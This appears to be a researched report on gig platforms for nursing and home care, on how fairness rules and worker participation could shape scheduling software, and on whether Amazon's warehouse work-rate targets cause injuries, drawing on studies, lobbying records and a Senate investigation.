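Fairwork interviewed 79 workers in ride-hailing, food delivery, elder care and healthcare, and rated 11 platforms on a ten-point scale. ShiftMed got two points, for paying at least the minimum wage and for clear contract terms. Papa, which sends companions to older people, got one for its contract terms. The other nine, including ShiftKey, Clipboard Health and CareRev, got none. Fairwork gives a point only when it finds enough evidence of good conditions, so a zero does not prove that a company lacks them.

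The Roosevelt, Fairwork and AI Now reports agree closely, but they share authors, and the nursing interviews come from the same Fairwork project. Their findings on working conditions therefore amount to a single body of evidence.

### The campaign to change the rules

AI Now's main new contribution is a survey of lobbying. Many American states require staffing agencies to register, check workers' credentials and report what they pay workers and charge facilities. The app companies argue that they are technology platforms and should be exempt from these rules.

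According to AI Now, at least 17 states have considered treating the platforms differently since 2022. Most considered bills, but the count includes a California ballot measure, later withdrawn, and rulemaking in Louisiana. An Ohio bill, supported by ShiftKey and Clipboard Health, would exempt platforms that use contractors from state laws on the minimum wage, overtime, workers' compensation and unemployment insurance. Colorado's law exempts platforms from all of the state's staffing agency rules.

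Measures were also in force in Iowa, Missouri, Tennessee and Utah by April 2026. Tennessee placed the platforms under its agency rules but allowed them to use contractors. Utah had no rules for nursing agencies, so its law added a duty to register. AI Now calls the whole campaign deregulation, a label that fits Colorado and Ohio much better than Utah.

In Wisconsin, a senator who supported an exemption bill compared the platforms to an online bulletin board, but a bulletin board does not vet its readers, score their work, track them or charge them a fee per shift. The state's union federation and insurers opposed the bill. The federation feared that facilities would replace employed staff. A representative of more than 500 long-term care facilities testified that it was hard to ensure that app workers had the right training. The bill did not pass.

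New York, by contrast, confirmed in 2025 that platforms must follow its staffing agency rules. Three platforms that had lobbied there, Clipboard Health, Nursa and Kare, were not operating in the state afterwards. AI Now does not establish that they left because of the law, but stricter rules could mean that some nurses lose an app they like. In the EU, the Platform Work Directive makes it easier for platform workers to claim employee status.

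### Unpaid time in home care

Home care workers can lose paid time even when they have a permanent employer. Clients mostly need help in the morning and evening, and carers have to drive from one client to the next. A carer might make five half-hour visits in the morning and five in the evening, with four 12-minute drives in each round. If her employer pays only for visits, she earns five hours' pay for six hours and 36 minutes of work. A rate of $25 an hour then comes to just under $19 for each hour worked, even if the long gap at midday counts as her own time.

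Salter, Vonk and Fromm explain in *Experiences of Digital Technology for Home Support Workers* that before 2016, carers in New Zealand received little or no pay for travel between clients or for gaps between shifts. A law that year made employers pay for travel time, but only at the minimum wage. It also capped payments for travel costs at 50 cents a kilometre, which fell behind the price of petrol.

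Another law, in 2017, raised pay and introduced guaranteed hours. Some providers responded by guaranteeing few hours, so they could adjust when clients' needs changed. Among the workers in Salter and colleagues' study, the guarantee most commonly lasted two weeks. If a client dies or moves into a care home, the carer soon loses the income from those visits.

Platforms that connect carers with private households distribute these losses in different ways. Rodríguez-Modroño and Medina-Calvo mapped 34 platforms in Spain, interviewed 22 workers and compared three business models.

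| Type of platform | How a carer gets work | What she gains | What she risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | Families choose from profiles; she pays a subscription | Sets her own price and hours | Heavy competition, non-payment, no contract |
| On-demand | The app allocates short jobs and steers the price | Quick access to work | Unpredictable income, suspension, unclear pay |
| Digital agency | The agency matches her with a family, which usually employs her | A contract and social security | Little say over the job; duties beyond the contract |

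One marketplace user said that a request for a carer drew at least 20 messages or calls within an hour. Carers are not paid for the time they spend answering such requests and polishing their profiles. A worker on an on-demand platform reported receiving €300 for 80 hours, or €3.75 an hour. Digital agencies offered more security, but a contract did not always protect the carer. One live-in carer found that the family expected her to work weekends that her contract did not include.

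Sixteen of the 22 interviewees were born in Latin America, and some had no work permit. For them, the alternative was often informal work that carried the same risks without an app. Rodríguez-Modroño and Medina-Calvo acknowledge that home care in Spain was informal long before platforms arrived. Their study is therefore better evidence of how the three models differ than of whether platforms made carers worse off.

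### Replies from the platforms' supporters

Supporters of the apps point out that many nurses choose them. The interviewees said repeatedly that they needed flexible hours to look after children, partners or parents, and two said they would leave healthcare if they couldn't do gig work. ShiftKey's general counsel has compared making platform workers employees to fitting "a square peg into a round hole".

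Workers benefit from choosing their shifts, and any reform that removed that choice would hurt people the reformers want to help. But employees can choose their shifts too, as they do at ShiftMed and another app company, Gale Healthcare Solutions. These companies pay taxes and insurance that their competitors avoid, so they may struggle to match those competitors' prices.

Nurses outside the apps are less enthusiastic about contracting. *The tech industry is applying an Uber-style ‘gigification’ model to nursing* (Bove, 2026) reports a 2024 survey of more than 500 nurses by the Massachusetts Nurses Association, a union, in which 59 per cent said they would not be interested in finding work through apps as independent contractors. This is consistent with the 19 interviewees' plans to stay, since people who already use an app are likely to be the ones it suits.

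As facilities say, the apps clearly fill gaps. SSM Health, a hospital group, filled 21,000 shifts through ShiftMed in one quarter. An empty shift is bad for patients and for the nurses who have to cover it. But the apps ease the wider shortage only if they add hours of nursing rather than just move nurses around.

The interviews suggest that platform work sometimes adds to the supply of care and sometimes may not. Aisha, a nursing assistant in Georgia, added to it by using ShiftKey to work extra shifts on top of a full-time job. A nursing assistant in Wisconsin may have added nothing, since she testified that she turned to platform work after a hospital system cut her hours. Wells and Spilda argue that the United States has enough nurses but too few decent jobs, because only about 3.3 million of its more than five million licensed registered nurses are employed as nurses. Some of the others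 must have retired or changed careers, so the gap overstates how many could return.

Temporary cover can also shift work onto permanent staff. Wells and Spilda cite a 2023 study by Chia Yu Lien, who found that nursing homes took in more residents to offset the cost of gig nurses. Their employed staff then had heavier caseloads and worked more weekends and holidays. On this account, employed staff's extra work partly funds the gig nurse's higher hourly rate, which may explain some of the hostility interviewees described.

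The most serious reply is that low public funding causes the harm and software only passes it on. A provider that receives a fixed sum for a half-hour visit has little money to cover travel to it, whether it plans the visit with an app or a paper diary.

New Zealand is a useful test because the government funds home care and mostly private, for-profit providers deliver it. Much of the evidence supports the funding argument. Carers were losing pay for travel before the current apps arrived, and a change in the law reduced the loss. The government funds care client by client, and providers in turn pay carers piecemeal. Salter and colleagues conclude that technology worsened failures that already existed. They recommend first that it be introduced alongside more funding and stronger accountability, and second that workers have a say in its design.

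The researchers also found harm that low funding does not fully explain. From 16 interviews and a focus group, they report that the apps often added to unpaid work and made carers constantly reachable, while the carers could not reach decision-makers or get enough information about their clients. Even a provider on a tight budget could put a client's care notes in the app or let carers comment on its design. One limitation is that an author works for the Public Service Association, a union that represents these workers. Another is that the study has no comparison group of providers without apps, so it can't measure how much of the harm the apps added.

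The American apps weaken the funding argument further. ShiftMed and ShiftKey sell shifts to the same kinds of facility, but ShiftMed employs its workers, while ShiftKey has used contractors who bid against each other. Low funding may make the cheaper arrangement attractive, but it did not force any company to auction shifts to the lowest bidder. More funding would also not, by itself, determine who pays for a cancelled visit. When New Zealand raised carers' pay and introduced guaranteed hours, some providers kept the guarantees low and left carers with the risk of cancellations.

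## The case for redesign: writing workers' and patients' interests into the system

One group of computer scientists and designers starts from choices like the low guarantees in New Zealand. They think scheduling software does harm mainly because of the goals its owners set for it, and that the people affected by the roster can help set better ones. In *Participatory Algorithmic Management*, Lee, Nigam and colleagues (2021) argued that workers should define their own well-being in a form a program can use, so that the software can be set to optimize for well-being as well as low cost.

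Optimisation research gives this view some support. In the four-client example, changing two weights sent every client back to a regular carer, and Kieu and colleagues got better continuity from the same carers by changing the formula. But a change that helps one party often leaves another worse off, so the designers need a rule for weighing their interests.

### Four ways to combine interests

In economics, a social welfare function combines the scores that each party gives to each possible decision into a single ranking. In *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, Chen and Hooker (2021) argue that AI systems should use these functions, partly because whoever picks one then has to justify the trade-off openly.

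Suppose a home care agency can choose between three rosters. The employer, the worker and the patient have each scored them, and a higher score is better.

| | Employer | Worker | Patient | Sum | Lowest score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roster A | 20 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 4 | 640 |
| Roster B | 12 | 10 | 8 | 30 | 8 | 960 |
| Roster C | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 | 9 | 729 |

A weighted sum multiplies each party's score by a weight and adds the results, much as home care scheduling programs already do with their penalties. With equal weights, the program selects A because the employer's score of 20 makes up for the worker's 4. If the other parties' weights stay equal, it switches to B once the worker's weight is more than one and a third times theirs.

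The sum also depends on who counts as a party, so treating "the worker" as one party is a decision about weights. In an agency with 20 carers and 60 clients, the program could instead add up every person's score. If they all score the rosters as in the table, roster C scores highest with 729 points, against 692 for B and 580 for A.

A hard minimum rules out any roster that leaves someone below a set level. If every party must score at least 5, A is ruled out and B has the highest total of the rosters left. A minimum of 9 leaves only C, and a minimum of 10 rules out all three. Minimums suit things that nobody should be able to trade away, such as sleep between shifts or a visit to give insulin. But they don't help people who are already above the minimum, and a minimum of 4 would have changed nothing here.

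The worst-off rule picks the roster whose lowest score is highest, which is C. It draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequality is justified only as far as it helps those who have least. If two rosters tie, a refinement called leximin compares their second-lowest scores, and so on. The rule can require large losses for a small gain. Roster C scores one point higher than B for the patient, but three points lower for the employer and one lower for the worker.

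To calculate the Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, the program subtracts each party's fallback (what it would get without an agreement) from its score, then multiplies the three gains. If all the fallbacks are zero, B wins with 960. Multiplying favours balanced results because raising the worker's score from 4 to 10 multiplies the product by two and a half, while cutting the employer's from 20 to 12 reduces it by only two-fifths.

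Three of these rules come from a single formula, alpha fairness. Setting its parameter, alpha, to zero gives the plain sum, and setting it to one gives the Nash product with zero fallbacks. As alpha grows, the formula approaches the worst-off rule. In this example B scores highest at every alpha from about 0.34 to about 8.5, so people who disagree quite strongly about how much equality matters could still agree on the roster.

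### How bargaining power enters the formula

The fallbacks are harder to agree on. Suppose the employer could fill the visits through an app if its own carers refused the roster, giving it a fallback worth 8 points. The worker's and the patient's fallbacks would still be zero.

| | Employer's gain | Worker's gain | Patient's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roster A | 12 | 4 | 8 | 384 |
| Roster B | 4 | 10 | 8 | 320 |
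| Roster C | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 |

Roster A now has the highest product, although nobody's view of any roster has changed. The switch happens once the employer's fallback exceeds six and two-thirds. The formula therefore reflects bargaining power, and a carer with no savings and no other employer nearby has very little of it.

Raising the worker's fallback has the opposite effect. If a union agreement or a second local employer raises it from zero to 2, A's product falls to 192 and B's to 256, so B again has the higher product. Unions could fairly cite this as a numerical version of their own argument.

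A designer could instead set every fallback to zero, on the grounds that a person's desperation should not count against her. The employer would still have reason to accept the result, because it gets 12 points from B and only 8 without a deal. Whether a designer should do this is a question about justice, which can't be settled by arithmetic.

New technology can also make someone worse off under the Nash rule. Suppose only B and C were possible before the agency bought its software. With the employer's fallback at 8, the rule picks B and the worker scores 10. If the software then makes A possible, the rule picks A and the worker drops to 4. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field's methods, notes this possible weakness and offers the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule as an answer. That rule aims to give every party the same share of the largest gain it could have had, but here it would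 still pick A. No roster gives exactly equal shares, and A comes closest because its worst-served party gets 40 per cent of its best possible gain, compared with 33 per cent under B.

### Scores that nobody can check

All of this assumes that a 9 from a worker means the same as a 9 from a client. It may not, because no common unit measures a missed family dinner against a late breakfast. The choice of scale alone can change the outcome. If the worker doubles all her scores by marking out of 20 instead of 10, B has the highest total instead of A. If the employer halves all its scores, the worst-off rule selects B instead of C.

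Doubling one party's scores and fallback doubles the Nash product for every roster, so the ranking stays the same. This makes the Nash product attractive where the parties measure their gains in different things, such as money, sleep and time with a carer.

None of the four rules stops people from misreporting. The worker in the example likes B best. She can get it under the sum by scoring A at 1 instead of 4, which cuts A's total to 29, or under the worst-off rule by scoring C at 7 instead of 9. The employer can also gain by misreporting under the Nash product. If its true fallback is 0 but it convinces the designer that its fallback is 7, A beats B by 416 to 400.

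People may also misreport out of fear, as nurses in the Toronto pilots may have done. Checking the scores would mean asking staff for reasons they may not want to give.

### What nurses mean by a fair roster

Uhde, Schlicker and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems*, interviewed three nurses at a retirement home and then tested the themes on a larger sample using short written scenarios. The nurses said that fairness in general meant equality, and one described the anger when one person gets three weekends off and another gets one. But when asked about a particular scheduling conflict, they wanted the decision to depend on need, so that a doctor's appointment took priority over a trip to the hairdresser.

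A single objective function has trouble weighing nurses' competing shift requests. A program can easily count weekends, but it can rank a doctor's appointment above a hairdresser's only if both nurses disclose their plans. The interviewees wanted to know why they had lost a shift request, yet one didn't want to tell everybody why she wanted to swap. Ranking requests by need can also be unfair. A younger nurse resented colleagues who assumed she was always free because she had no children.

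The nurses also cared about whether anyone had consulted them. One complained, "You cannot just decide over my head." Her complaint would have stood even if a program had predicted her wishes perfectly.

In *Experiential Benefits of Interactive Conflict Negotiation Practices in Computer-Supported Shift Planning*, Uhde, Laschke and Hassenzahl (2022) tested the value of involving workers in resolving scheduling conflicts. They asked 94 German-speaking healthcare workers to read scenarios in which two colleagues wanted the same time off. In some scenarios software settled the conflict, and in others the colleagues negotiated. Participants rated negotiation better for well-being, fairness and team spirit. The researchers separated the outcome from the process, so getting the time off could not explain the difference.

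Nurses who negotiate can also find solutions that the software misses. If two nurses want Friday off, one for a concert and the other to meet a friend, they may find that the friend can come on Thursday instead. The software has only their requests for Friday. However, the experiment doesn't capture how hard negotiating can be. Its participants read about a friendly negotiation, which is easier than negotiating at the end of a night shift with a colleague who never gives way.

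Uhde and colleagues describe an earlier attempt at self-scheduling, in which more than 70 registered nurses on one unit wrote almost the whole roster themselves. At first the nurses felt more in control and patient care improved. Later some shifts went uncovered, the nurses stopped working together to fill them, and the head nurse went back to the old process. Uhde and colleagues therefore favour a mixture in which staff negotiate over the few dates that matter to them and software fills in the rest.

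### Teaching a program what workers prefer

Preference elicitation methods measure how much people value different options, often by having them choose between them. Lee and colleagues combined these methods with participatory design, in which the people a system will affect help to design it. They interviewed nine shift workers and two managers to learn which features of a schedule mattered, then built a web tool that 25 other shift workers used.

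Each worker picked the features she cared about, such as total hours, weekdays only or the same days every week, and said how important each was. The tool then showed her pairs of schedules, about 28 on average, and she chose the one she preferred from each pair. A statistical model used her choices to estimate how much weight she gave each feature. She compared these weights with the ones she had stated at the start and kept whichever set described her preferences better.

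The workers did the same for fairness by choosing which of two colleagues should get a shift. They mostly put reliability and performance first and need second, and gave seniority the least weight. The German nurses never cited performance, but they were discussing who should get time off. Most of Lee's participants were paid by the hour, so for them an extra shift was a benefit. Home care may need both kinds of fairness, because carers can have too few paid hours and too few free evenings in the same week.

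Workers' schedule preferences varied so much that nearly every feature mattered most to someone, which supports the case for asking people individually. One worker first said that total hours mattered most, then found from her own choices that she cared more about working only on weekdays.

The models predicted workers' choices between colleagues correctly 84 per cent of the time, but their choices between schedules only 56 per cent of the time, when guessing would get half right. Even so, 15 of the 25 workers preferred the schedule weights the models had learned to the ones they had stated themselves. Lee and colleagues noticed that workers paid more attention to the weights than to the accuracy figure. A worker may therefore feel that a model understands her even when it predicts her choices little better than chance.

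The three managers in the study, all from fast food, liked the idea. They preferred schedules that satisfied everyone about equally over schedules with the highest total satisfaction, and they suggested rotating whose wishes came first. But nobody used the models to run a live roster, and only two of the 25 workers were in healthcare.

IFOW, a British research institute on the future of work, asks whether every preference can or should be turned into a number, and how often preferences would need to be collected again to keep a system's model up to date. A carer whose mother falls ill in March needs a different roster from the one she described in January. In related work outside ordinary employment, Zhang, Boltz and colleagues, including Lee, asked gig workers to help design alternatives to the way platforms manage them.

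### Participatory rosters on real wards

Finnish hospitals have put participatory scheduling software into use, beyond the prototype stage. *The Effect of Using Participatory Working Time Scheduling Software on Employee Well-Being* (Shiri, Karhula and colleagues, 2021) examines software that lets staff enter the shifts they want, see who else is working and negotiate changes. Each ward sets its own rules, for example on how many nights everyone must do. The head nurse approves the final roster for three weeks at a time.

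The researchers compared 881 users with 1,144 staff whose head nurses made the schedule in the traditional way. After two years, users were about a third as likely to report low control over their shifts. They were also 30 per cent less likely to sleep six hours or less a night, and 26 per cent less likely to rate their ability to work as poor. The two groups did not differ in psychological distress, general health or conflict between work and family life.

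The hospitals chose which wards got the software, so the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. Some differences remained, including in how much control staff had at the start. All 402 people they dropped because of missing answers at follow-up were non-users, which could also distort the comparison. The gain in control is large enough that a fair amount of bias would not account for all of it. The result for ability to work is much less certain, because its margin of error comes close to including zero.

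Giving staff more say in scheduling doesn't automatically give them healthier hours. Tucker, Epstein and Dahlgren (2026), in *Promoting Sustainable Work Hours Through Participatory Scheduling*, surveyed 248 nurses and assistants at two Swedish hospitals and matched their answers to records of the hours they had worked. Staff who felt they had influence and support were happier with their hours and thought less often about leaving. But how wards ran the scheduling process had little connection with how tiring the schedules were. The response rate was only 29 per cent, and a single survey can't show what caused what.

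Some staff schedule their shifts close together to get a longer break afterwards. A nurse may give such a roster a 10 although it is bad for her sleep and for the patient she sees in her twelfth hour. A roster can therefore score differently on what a worker wants, what is good for her and what is good for her patients. Tucker and colleagues recommend that software warn of unhealthy schedules and that managers discuss them with staff. They also cite earlier research suggesting that less assertive employees can lose out when colleagues compete for the best shifts.

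Patients have had far less say. The scheduling studies asked staff and managers, and a client with dementia could hardly compare 28 pairs of schedules. A relative could answer for her, but a daughter who has to leave for work at eight may prefer an early visit that her mother would hate.

### Data that home care workers collect themselves

Scores and preferences are of little use if the program has no data on part of the work. In *Exploring Data-Driven Advocacy in Home Healthcare Work*, Ming, Tolera and colleagues (2025) helped home care workers in New York State record that part themselves. The researchers worked with a union-affiliated organisation and a coalition that includes older and disabled people, and the study drew on 11 workers and 15 advocates.

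The team adapted WeClock, an open-source phone app that logs location and movement. They added questions about unpaid tasks in home care, a place to upload timesheets and payslips, and a short journal to fill in after each shift. The workers used it for four to eight weeks and wrote 138 journal entries. They reported paying bus or taxi fares 36 times and arriving early or leaving late 19 times. In 113 entries, they said they were satisfied with their work.

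Collecting the data revealed pay problems for only two workers, and the sums were small, but a roster would not have shown either problem. For one worker, the researchers found a discrepancy of about half an hour between the hours the app tracked, the hours her employer recorded and the hours on her payslip. The other noticed, while uploading her payslips, that her employer had not paid her overtime for a holiday.

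Ming and colleagues also found that such records are hard to collect. Poor phone connections made locations unreliable, and few workers uploaded timesheets unless a researcher guided them. Location data showed where a worker was but not what she was doing. Some workers saw nothing to report because they regarded staying late as part of the job.

The workers worried more about their clients' privacy than their own, which the advocates had not expected. One turned off location tracking because it might reveal a client's address. Several were willing to let employers see their data. But records that prove unpaid work can also show that a carer broke the agency's rules, and one worker feared that writing down the extra things she did for clients could get someone fired.

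Advocates said the findings mostly confirmed what they already knew, and that they would need data from hundreds of workers to persuade policymakers. One organiser feared that workers who had reported a problem would feel they had done their part and would not go on to act together. One worker said she could not defend herself against her employer alone, whatever the data showed.

### What if the employer ignores the formula?

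A fair formula changes little if the employer can alter its weights or overrule the roster it produces. The closest test comes from American retail and fast food, where several cities and one state have passed "Fair Workweek" laws since 2015. The laws generally require about two weeks' notice of schedules and extra pay for late changes, unless the worker agrees to the change in writing. Many software companies have built these rules into their products. For *Regulating Algorithmic Management*, Lynn, Kim and colleagues (2025) interviewed 38 regulators, lawyers, worker advocates, managers and workers about how this has worked in practice.

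Some managers got around the rules without changing the software. Regulators said that some systems let managers choose the reason for a schedule change, and that some managers picked the one that avoided the extra pay. Other managers told staff not to rely on the schedule posted in advance. Many arranged shifts by phone or group chat, outside the software. One worker got a shift by going to his manager's office, although about 15 people had already applied for it in the app.

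In other cases the design itself favoured the employer. One regulator described an app that first asked workers to give up their extra pay, and showed the option of taking it only to those who refused. The regulator told the developers that this was cheating. The example shows that a program can contain a rule and still defeat the rule's purpose. The interviews can't show how common such tricks are, and the researchers did not speak to software companies directly.

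Designers reply that many of these failures result from design choices. One manager's software marked illegal rest gaps with a small triangle. She sometimes overlooked it and wished the software would refuse to save the schedule instead. Lynn and colleagues also suggest letting workers withdraw their consent and tell regulators anonymously if a manager pressured them into giving it. They want regulators to inspect the screens that workers see as well as the records that employers hand over.

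The reply has limits, and Lynn and colleagues acknowledge some of them. A fully automated system repeats its mistakes, and if nobody can overrule it, it cannot adjust a shift when a worker's child is sick. Workers in Lee's study wanted a person to approve the schedule for that reason. But a manager who can fix a bad roster can also spoil a good one, so the designers' answer depends on someone outside the firm being able to see which has happened. Some newer enforcement agencies lack the staff to analyse the data, and one regulator doubted that any software company would write special rules for a city as small as Hoboken.

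## Do measured work rates injure workers?

Rostering software sets when people work. Warehouse software also measures how fast they work, and there is far more data on injuries in warehouses than in care. Much of the evidence concerns Amazon, which has more than 740,000 workers in over 1,000 American warehouses. The fullest account is *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP), then chaired by Bernie Sanders. Amazon rejects most of the report's conclusions.

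### How a warehouse sets and enforces a rate

Like the Indian grocery warehouse, Amazon uses scans to track each worker's productivity, which it measures in items per hour. In its robotic warehouses, robots carry shelves to a picker, who takes out the item shown on her screen and puts it in a bin. Pickers told the Senate committee of targets between 350 and 450 items an hour. Workers who seal small packages had a target of 600 an hour, or one every six seconds.

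Amazon also tracks the average time between scans, which it calls takt time. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less over his whole shift, or about 277 items an hour. Stretching, going to the toilet and waiting for a broken machine all counted against him. If he lost 10 minutes in an hour, he would have to scan an item every 11 seconds for the other 50 minutes to make up for it.

The software counts idle time separately. At a warehouse in Washington State, it recorded 48 minutes of idle time for a worker in one morning. He said he had needed the toilet several times. His manager excused 14 minutes for the walk there and back and gave him a written warning for the other 34. France's data regulator has fined the company over its tracking of workers.

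Each week, Amazon compares workers who do the same job at the same site. The slowest 5 per cent may receive a warning, and repeated warnings can lead to dismissal, although the company says this is rare. In 2020, a worker also had to be working at half the expected rate or less to get a warning. The committee could not establish whether that condition still applied.

Among 200 pickers, there are always ten in the slowest 5 per cent, however fast everyone works. Without the condition, all ten are at risk every week, and one of them can leave the group only by overtaking a colleague. If the condition applies and the expected rate is 300 an hour, only those of the ten who pick 150 or fewer an hour are at risk, and there may be none.

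Targets can also rise with colleagues' output. By the end of 2024, four US states had required employers to disclose quotas, but Amazon has repeatedly denied having fixed ones. In its published reply to the Senate report, Amazon says it bases its expectations on what the team at each site is achieving in a given week, adjusted for things like the season. The company offers this as proof that the targets are achievable. They probably are for most people that week, but that doesn't show that workers can safely meet them for years.

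Many workstations also have games in which a worker advances by working faster. According to an Amazon auditing tool, the games raised productivity by 20 per cent over time. Amazon says the games are voluntary, but if enough of a team plays, the target could rise for those who don't.

### Pace, repetition and rest

A high work rate could injure workers in several ways. Hurrying may make them careless or lead them to skip precautions. One worker told the committee that people were "scared to take time to grab step stools" because they wanted to meet their rate. Repeating a movement can wear out tendons even if the worker isn't hurrying. Missed rest leaves muscles too little time to recover.

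Pace and repetition are easy to confuse as causes of injury because the number of repetitions depends on both pace and hours worked. A picker who handles 300 items an hour makes 2,700 picks in nine hours. Spending one of those hours resting or on a different task cuts that to 2,400 without changing her pace. She needs a lower target if pace is the problem, but moving her to another job for part of the day could be enough if the cause is repetition.

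Musculoskeletal disorders, which affect muscles, tendons, joints and spinal discs, made up 57 per cent of the injuries Amazon reported to the US government in 2023. This is consistent with repetitive work causing injuries, though a single hurried lift can also strain a back.

### What Amazon's own studies found

The committee's staff interviewed 135 workers who had all chosen to come forward, so their accounts can't show how common injuries are. Amazon makes the same objection and adds that many of the accounts are anonymous. Amazon's internal studies are better evidence, because the company did them with its own data and for its own use. But the company gave the committee only eight documents about them and none of the underlying data.

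Project Soteria began in 2020, after total injury rates at Amazon's warehouses fell 40 per cent below their 2019 level early in the pandemic. The team analysed data on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks and tested 42 possible explanations, including the weight people lifted and customer demand. It concluded that Amazon had helped reduce injuries by temporarily pausing warnings for slow work and by letting staff take unlimited unpaid time off for about two months. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slow work. Each additional 15 hours of flexible time off was associated with a 15 per cent lower chance of reporting an injury.

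The team asked to keep the pause on warnings and to test more generous time off. Amazon's leaders refused and asked for ideas that would not reduce productivity or delay deliveries. In October 2020 the company resumed warnings for the slowest 3 per cent of workers, as the team had by then suggested. It later returned to warning the slowest 5 per cent. In 2022 the team proposed a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each new robotic shelf arrived. Amazon dropped the idea after another internal team criticised the analysis.

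Soteria's findings are suggestive, but the pandemic changed many things in the warehouses at once. The comparisons between workers have a different weakness, because the data would look the same if the injury had come first. A picker whose shoulder hurts may slow down, get a warning for it and report the injury a week later. She may also use up her time off because of the pain.

In 2021 another study, Project Elderwand, estimated that the strain on the lower back becomes too great above 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift. The average picker did 2,398. The team estimated that enforcing the limit would cut the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1 per cent. The limit would cut the average number of picks by the same percentage, so the estimate seems to assume that risk is proportional to repetition.

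The same study also found that each extra 100 items in a shift raised the risk of injury by 0.7 to 0.9 per cent, which suggests a much smaller benefit. If those are relative increases, picking 458 fewer items would reduce the risk by only 3 to 4 per cent.

Elderwand's team proposed that workstations pause new assignments for anyone picking too fast to stay within the limit. Amazon tested this in a small trial, but a company witness testified that the software had failed to hold workers to the limit. The team had also written beforehand that the trial would be too small to measure any effect on injuries. Amazon says that "the intervention was ineffective", but the trial could not show whether an enforced limit would prevent injuries.

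A test of job rotation gives better evidence about cause. From April to June 2021, pickers at a Washington warehouse spent at least a quarter of each shift on another task, and initial results showed half as many musculoskeletal disorders. Their picking rate fell at first from 300 to 260 an hour but ended above 300. A quarter less picking would bring the average picker in Elderwand's data down to about 1,800 picks a shift, below the limit.

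This suggests that repetition can injure pickers independently of their hourly speed. However, there may have been few injuries in three months at one site, and the committee does not report how many there were or compare the site with another. Amazon says it now rotates workers between jobs at some warehouses. Some workers told the committee that managers did this inconsistently, or only between the jobs with the most injuries.

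### Why fast workers can have fewer injuries

Core AI, the team that criticised Soteria in 2022, found that faster workers had fewer injuries. Those who averaged 250 items an hour had roughly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. It suggested that some workers have a higher "intrinsic likelihood of injury", which it called frailty.

Both teams could be right. Suppose an experienced picker has a 4 per cent yearly risk of injury at 250 items an hour and 5 per cent at 300, while a new picker has an 8 per cent risk at 150 and 10 per cent at 200. At their normal speeds of 250 and 150, the experienced picker has half the new picker's risk, but working 50 items an hour faster raises the risk for either of them by a quarter. Comparing fast workers with slow ones therefore can't show how raising the target for both would affect their risk of injury.

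Core AI's economists and engineers acknowledged much of this. They had no data on targets, and they noted that workers with a high target might rush and get injured more often. They also couldn't track workers over time, so they couldn't tell which workers were slow because of an earlier injury.

In a separate analysis, Amazon's Business Intelligence team found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries at robotic warehouses, but a weak one or none at several other types of site. An Amazon witness called the analysis unreliable, partly because it did not account for how long people had worked there.

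### Amazon's injury rate against other warehouses

Amazon argues that if speed caused injuries, its injury rate would have risen as its deliveries got faster. Instead, the rate fell by 28 per cent between 2019 and 2023, and the rate of injuries that led to at least a day off work fell by 75 per cent. The company says it delivers faster because it keeps products closer to customers and has removed steps from the process. That is plausible, but it means delivery times are weak evidence of how fast pickers work, so the trend is a poor test of whether their pace is safe.

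The rates below are injuries per 100 full-time workers. They include only "recordable" injuries, which employers must report to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal safety regulator. These are mainly injuries that need more than first aid or lead to time off or restricted work.

| Year | Amazon warehouses | All US warehouses with 1,000 or more workers |
|---|---|---|
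| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

Amazon's improvement came almost entirely in 2020, when the pandemic policies that Soteria studied were in place. Its injury rate in 2023 was nearly the same as in 2020. Measuring from 2019 also makes the improvement look larger, because the rate that year was 24 per cent higher than in 2017. Measured from 2017, the fall is only about 10 per cent.

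Amazon employs nearly 80 per cent of the people who work in large warehouses, so when it compares its injury rate with the average for large warehouses, as it prefers to do, it is largely measuring itself against its own record. In 2023 its rate was about a third higher than the average for all American warehouses, which was 4.8. The Senate HELP Committee calculated that Amazon's rate was nearly double that of other companies' warehouses in every year from 2017 to 2023.

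Amazon replies that the warehouses in its comparison average 1,400 workers, so small warehouses are a poor match. It compares its delivery operations with courier firms, and its injury rate there is 6.3, below the industry average of 9.7. Its point about types of work is fair, and the committee did not match individual sites by size and function.

The committee's figures stop at 2023. Newer national statistics can't show whether Amazon has improved since, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* gives rates by industry, not by company.

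### Reporting, robots and turnover

Differences in reporting could distort these comparisons. Many Amazon warehouses have first aid rooms, and the committee suspects that staff there delay sending injured workers to doctors, which can keep an injury off the official record. At a warehouse near St Louis, OSHA found that 8 per cent of injuries with any follow-up visit led to ten or more visits. An Amazon spokesperson told Axios, in *Amazon manipulates worker injury data, Senate panel's probe alleges* (2024), that there was "zero truth" to claims of systematic under-reporting. Amazon also says that an OSHA investigation of its records found only small clerical errors.

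If Amazon records too few injuries, its true rate is even further above that of other warehouses. Poor reporting could explain the gap only if other companies miss a larger share of their injuries than Amazon does, which is possible because a small warehouse with no safety staff may keep worse records.

Injury figures also depend on which injuries are counted. At one type of Amazon warehouse, the company documented more than 18,000 musculoskeletal disorders from 2018 to 2020, but only 5,775 were recordable. An earlier Senate report included minor injuries and put the rate at nearly 45 per 100 workers during the week of Amazon's Prime Day sale in 2019. Injury rates normally describe a full year. If this one did, fewer than one worker in 100 was hurt that week, but Engadget's *Bernie Sanders claims nearly half of Amazon warehouse workers were injured* took the rate to mean that almost half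 the workforce was.

Robots make it harder to isolate the effect of a work-rate target because they change pace, repetition and rest together. A picker who no longer walks between shelves puts less strain on her legs but loses a break from reaching. Amazon now has more than a million robots, and IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) reports an expert's view that they could "dictate the pace of work".

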